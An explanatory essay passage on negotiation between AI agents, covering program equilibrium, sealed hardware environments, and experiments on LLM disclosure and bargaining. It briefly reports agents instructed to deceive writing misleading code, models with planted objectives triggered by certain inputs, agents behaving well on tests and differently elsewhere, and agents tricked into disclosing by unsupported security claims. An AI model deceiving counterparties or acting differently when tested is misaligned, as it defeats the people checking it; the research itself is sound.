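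Of the three conditions, only incentive compatibility no longer applies. Every agent still expects to gain by taking part, and no outsider adds money. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved more generally that any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if each type expects at least what it would get when the others punish it.

The threat not to trade has to be real, because a seller who values the item at $0 would gain more from ordinary haggling and joins only if the other program would refuse to haggle. The same preference for haggling is why this seller would not delegate to a mediator.

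The disclosure must be conditional, because a seller who simply proves that its limit is $60 invites an offer of $60.01. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example from war, even a strong country may refuse to prove its strength, because inspectors who assess its army would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and the other country could then attack there. If it can't reveal its strength without revealing the weak point, it may stay silent and end up fighting. With conditional disclosure, it admits inspectors only if the other side's program rules out that attack and accepts a suitable division of the territory.

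The basic construction, like Tennenholtz's, recognises only the agreed program. A second version simulates the other program to see what it would do. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, it discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. An agent that submits a different program can exploit this, but its gain is at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%. The programs must also be unable to detect whether they are in a simulation, since one that could might cooperate there and defect in the real game.

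DiGiovanni and Clifton present this as an ideal standard that no current AI system meets. The agents need a shared source of random numbers, a common prior and an agreed outcome. Each must also be able to confirm that the code it reads is the code that runs, without the code revealing the private value too early.

### A sealed room that forgets

Hardware can supply part of this. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. It can issue an *attestation*, a signed proof of which program is running inside. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents negotiate inside a TEE, which deletes everything they disclosed if they don't reach a deal.

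Their model concerns an inventor who needs an investor. Suppose an invention is worth $100 with investment and $40 without it. The investor won't pay before seeing the invention, but once they have seen it, they could use it for free. The inventor therefore doesn't show it and keeps $40, and the other $60 is lost.

In the sealed environment, the inventor's agent shows the whole invention to the investor's agent. A price of $70 splits the extra $60 evenly, giving each side $30. If both agents accept, the environment releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor. If either refuses, the environment deletes the session, so the investor can no longer take the idea without paying.

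This is only as safe as the hardware. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each breach has a probability p of detection and detection costs a provider C, the arrangement protects secrets worth up to

k × C × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a 50% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, one provider can protect a secret worth $1 million, and three can protect a secret worth $21 million. If the invention were worth more than that, the inventor would disclose only part of it. The formula assumes that detections are independent. That assumption would fail if all the providers used a chip with the same flaw.

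The agents can also make mistakes, but a budget cap limits how much the investor's agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. In an example where inventions are worth up to $100 and the inventor gets 60% of the value, the investor still profits on average with pricing errors of up to $60, compared with $40 without the cap.

A cryptographic alternative is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But the buyer has to know which statements to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who gets proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds, assumes it is a forklift and receives an elephant. Inspecting the product in a sealed room avoids this problem.

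Such proofs may suit mediators better, because the parties to a dispute can't otherwise check whether a mediator that hides information followed its rules. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a protocol in which a designer commits to rules, even secret ones, and later proves that the outcome follows from those rules and the reported values.

A sealed environment keeps information private but doesn't verify it. The arrangement is promising for goods of hidden quality, such as an invention, a dataset or a piece of software, because the investor's agent can examine them, but it can't check a price limit this way. *Conditional Recall* (2025) suggests that parties could share their valuations in such an environment, knowing that the other side can't use them later. That removes one reason to withhold them, but a seller whose true limit is $60 can still enter $72. The inventor's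 model avoids this problem by assuming that both sides know what share of the invention's value the inventor could earn alone.

### Whether agents trust the room

A language model can't sense what hardware it runs on, so it relies on its prompt and tools for that information. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested ten models as agents for inventors. A buyer's agent asked about the invention, and another model rated how much the reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The table shows the average ratings over 2,000 replies.

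| What the inventor's agent learned | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.30 |
| It is in a TEE, with no means of checking | 0.45 |
| It is in a TEE, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is in a TEE, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

An unsupported claim that the room was safe increased disclosure almost as much as a successful check, so a dishonest buyer could get more out of these agents by simply making that claim. All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, but the effect of a passed check varied by model. Disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 0.57 to 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, perhaps because the mention of security made it more cautious.

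None of the models was actually in a TEE, and the experiment covered only a first reply, not a whole negotiation. But an earlier trial by Bottazzi and Park suggests the same pattern. Models playing the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate in a supposedly sealed setting. If agents withhold information even in a secure environment, their owners pay for the security and get little benefit from it.

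### Knowing the other side's priorities

Disclosure also helps only if agents use what they learn. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Each had its own private weights for the terms. In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The main experiment used Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations per condition. A score of 0 is no better than walking away, and 1 is an agent's ideal deal.

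| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer's average score over completed deals rose and the seller's fell. With failed negotiations counted as zero, the two sides' combined score fell from 0.95 to 0.87, so the information also made the pair worse off.

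The agents had understood what they read, as more than 70% of an informed buyer's stated beliefs about the seller's priorities were correct by the middle of a negotiation. Informed sellers also did better than uninformed ones. But when making offers, sellers moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted without asking for anything in return. A seller that gave up its preferred car model or interior got essentially the same price as one that didn't. The final price depended far more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

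Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name a concession and a matching demand before each offer. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and did not bring the deals any closer to the best possible ones.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, which both date from 2025, and newer models may be better at exploiting such knowledge. But even GPT-6 Sol did worse with exact values than with rankings in *Who Should Know What?*, so full information alone doesn't lead language models to an efficient deal. The construction for conditional disclosure uses a fixed rule to turn the revealed values into a price, and an ordinary program can apply that rule without haggling.

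### Language models that write readable programs

Agents in program games must be able to write strategies and understand those of others. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested both skills in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. When they replaced all the names in the code with random strings, it was still right 84% of the time, so it was mostly following the logic. It had more trouble with strategies that use random numbers.

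In the second experiment, agents running on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play the repeated dilemma and a coin-collecting game on a grid. After each match, they saw the opponent's code and could rewrite their own. Some were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped, including in how they presented their code.

Agents of all three kinds generally scored best against the non-deceptive ones, but the others exploited them only moderately. Only the deceptive agents often wrote code mainly to mislead, but they did not score much higher than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types spread, the pure score-maximisers took over in the coin game, while in the dilemma a population could settle on either the non-deceptive type or the deceptive one.

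These results are limited evidence about program equilibrium. Each match lasted ten rounds, so a program could cooperate by copying its opponent's last move without reading any code. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards, especially in the dilemma, where simple reciprocal strategies worked well. The players also had no private values, so they didn't have to prove anything about their goals.

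### What an inspector can learn about a neural network

The programs in these experiments are short Python scripts, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that no one can read as a strategy. One way around this is to treat the prompt as the program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) mentions this possibility, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of each other's code. But a prompt that tells an agent to sell at the midpoint does not guarantee that it will. The weights may make the agent favour closing deals or, as in the planted-objective experiments, give it an aim that shows up only on certain inputs.

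An agent could instead let the other side test it, but this may achieve little. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but behaves however the player chooses, the only stable outcomes without randomisation are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means everyone defects. Tests on a list of sample negotiations allow this kind of substitution, because an agent can behave well on the tests and differently elsewhere. Testing deters bad behaviour only if the agent can't distinguish a test from a real negotiation.

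An attestation helps with the narrower problem of an owner showing one agent and using another, because it can show that a certain model with a certain prompt is running now. It would have to cover the whole negotiation, or the owner could change the instructions after the inspection. It also doesn't show what the weights lead the model to do. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers worked together on it.

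Even perfect inspection of an agent would not reveal its owner's true limit. Suppose two agents have fully readable goals, reveal the limits in their prompts and trade at the midpoint. The seller's owner, who would take $60, can write $65 in the prompt, and the buyer's owner, who would pay $80, can write $61.67. Both agents then honestly reveal false limits, and the sale fails. The owners are playing the sealed-price game that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed, with the same equilibrium and the same losses, so incentive compatibility still fully constrains what they can achieve.

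Conditional disclosure therefore works fully only for facts that an owner can't just type in, such as a rival buyer's signed offer of $60, a supplier's metered electricity costs, or a firm's record of what it paid for its last thousand orders. A seller wants to show that its limit is high, and the rival offer proves that it is at least $60. A buyer can assume that a seller who shows no offer has none, much as buyers assume poor quality when a seller offers no proof of it. But an owner who values a bicycle only out of fondness has no such evidence to show.

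### The advantage of committing first

Programs that can bind themselves can commit to harsh terms. Suppose the seller, who values the good at $60, and the buyer, who values it at $80, can prove those values. Program equilibrium allows any price from $60 to $80, so each side wants to commit to the price that suits it best. A harsh program refuses any deal that gives it less than $18 of the $20 gain. A flexible program splits the gain evenly with another flexible program but accepts $2 from a harsh one.

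| | Buyer flexible | Buyer harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Seller flexible | $10 each | Seller $2, buyer $18 |
| Seller harsh | Seller $18, buyer $2 | Nothing |

If the seller publishes a harsh program first, the buyer can read it and does best by accepting the $2. This ability hurts the buyer here, because the seller would have no reason to threaten a buyer known never to read the code. If both choose at the same time, in one equilibrium each chooses a harsh program 80% of the time. They then fail to trade in 64% of meetings and earn $3.60 each on average, even though neither has any private information left.

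A budget can serve the same purpose in the sealed room. Stephenson and colleagues point out that an investor might deliberately give its agent too little money. Suppose an invention is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100, and is worth half as much without investment. An investor whose agent has enough money pays three quarters of the value and gains $12.50 on average. Capping the budget at $50 raises that average gain to $16.67, and every inventor still does at least as well by selling as by working alone. The owner of a $100 invention gets $50 instead of $75, no more than it could have earned alone. If the invention is divisible, the inventor's agent can respond by offering only part of it. The two sides could also inspect the budget before they begin.

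DiGiovanni and Clifton think agents can avoid such failures only if they agree on a target outcome or are flexible about which fair outcome to accept. For example, a program could accept several reasonable splits but refuse any that leaves it with less than $8 of the $20. The other side then gains nothing by demanding $18, as long as it reads this program before committing to its own. A platform could resolve the problem of who commits first by admitting only programs that use a published split, but the agents would then depend on an outside enforcer again.
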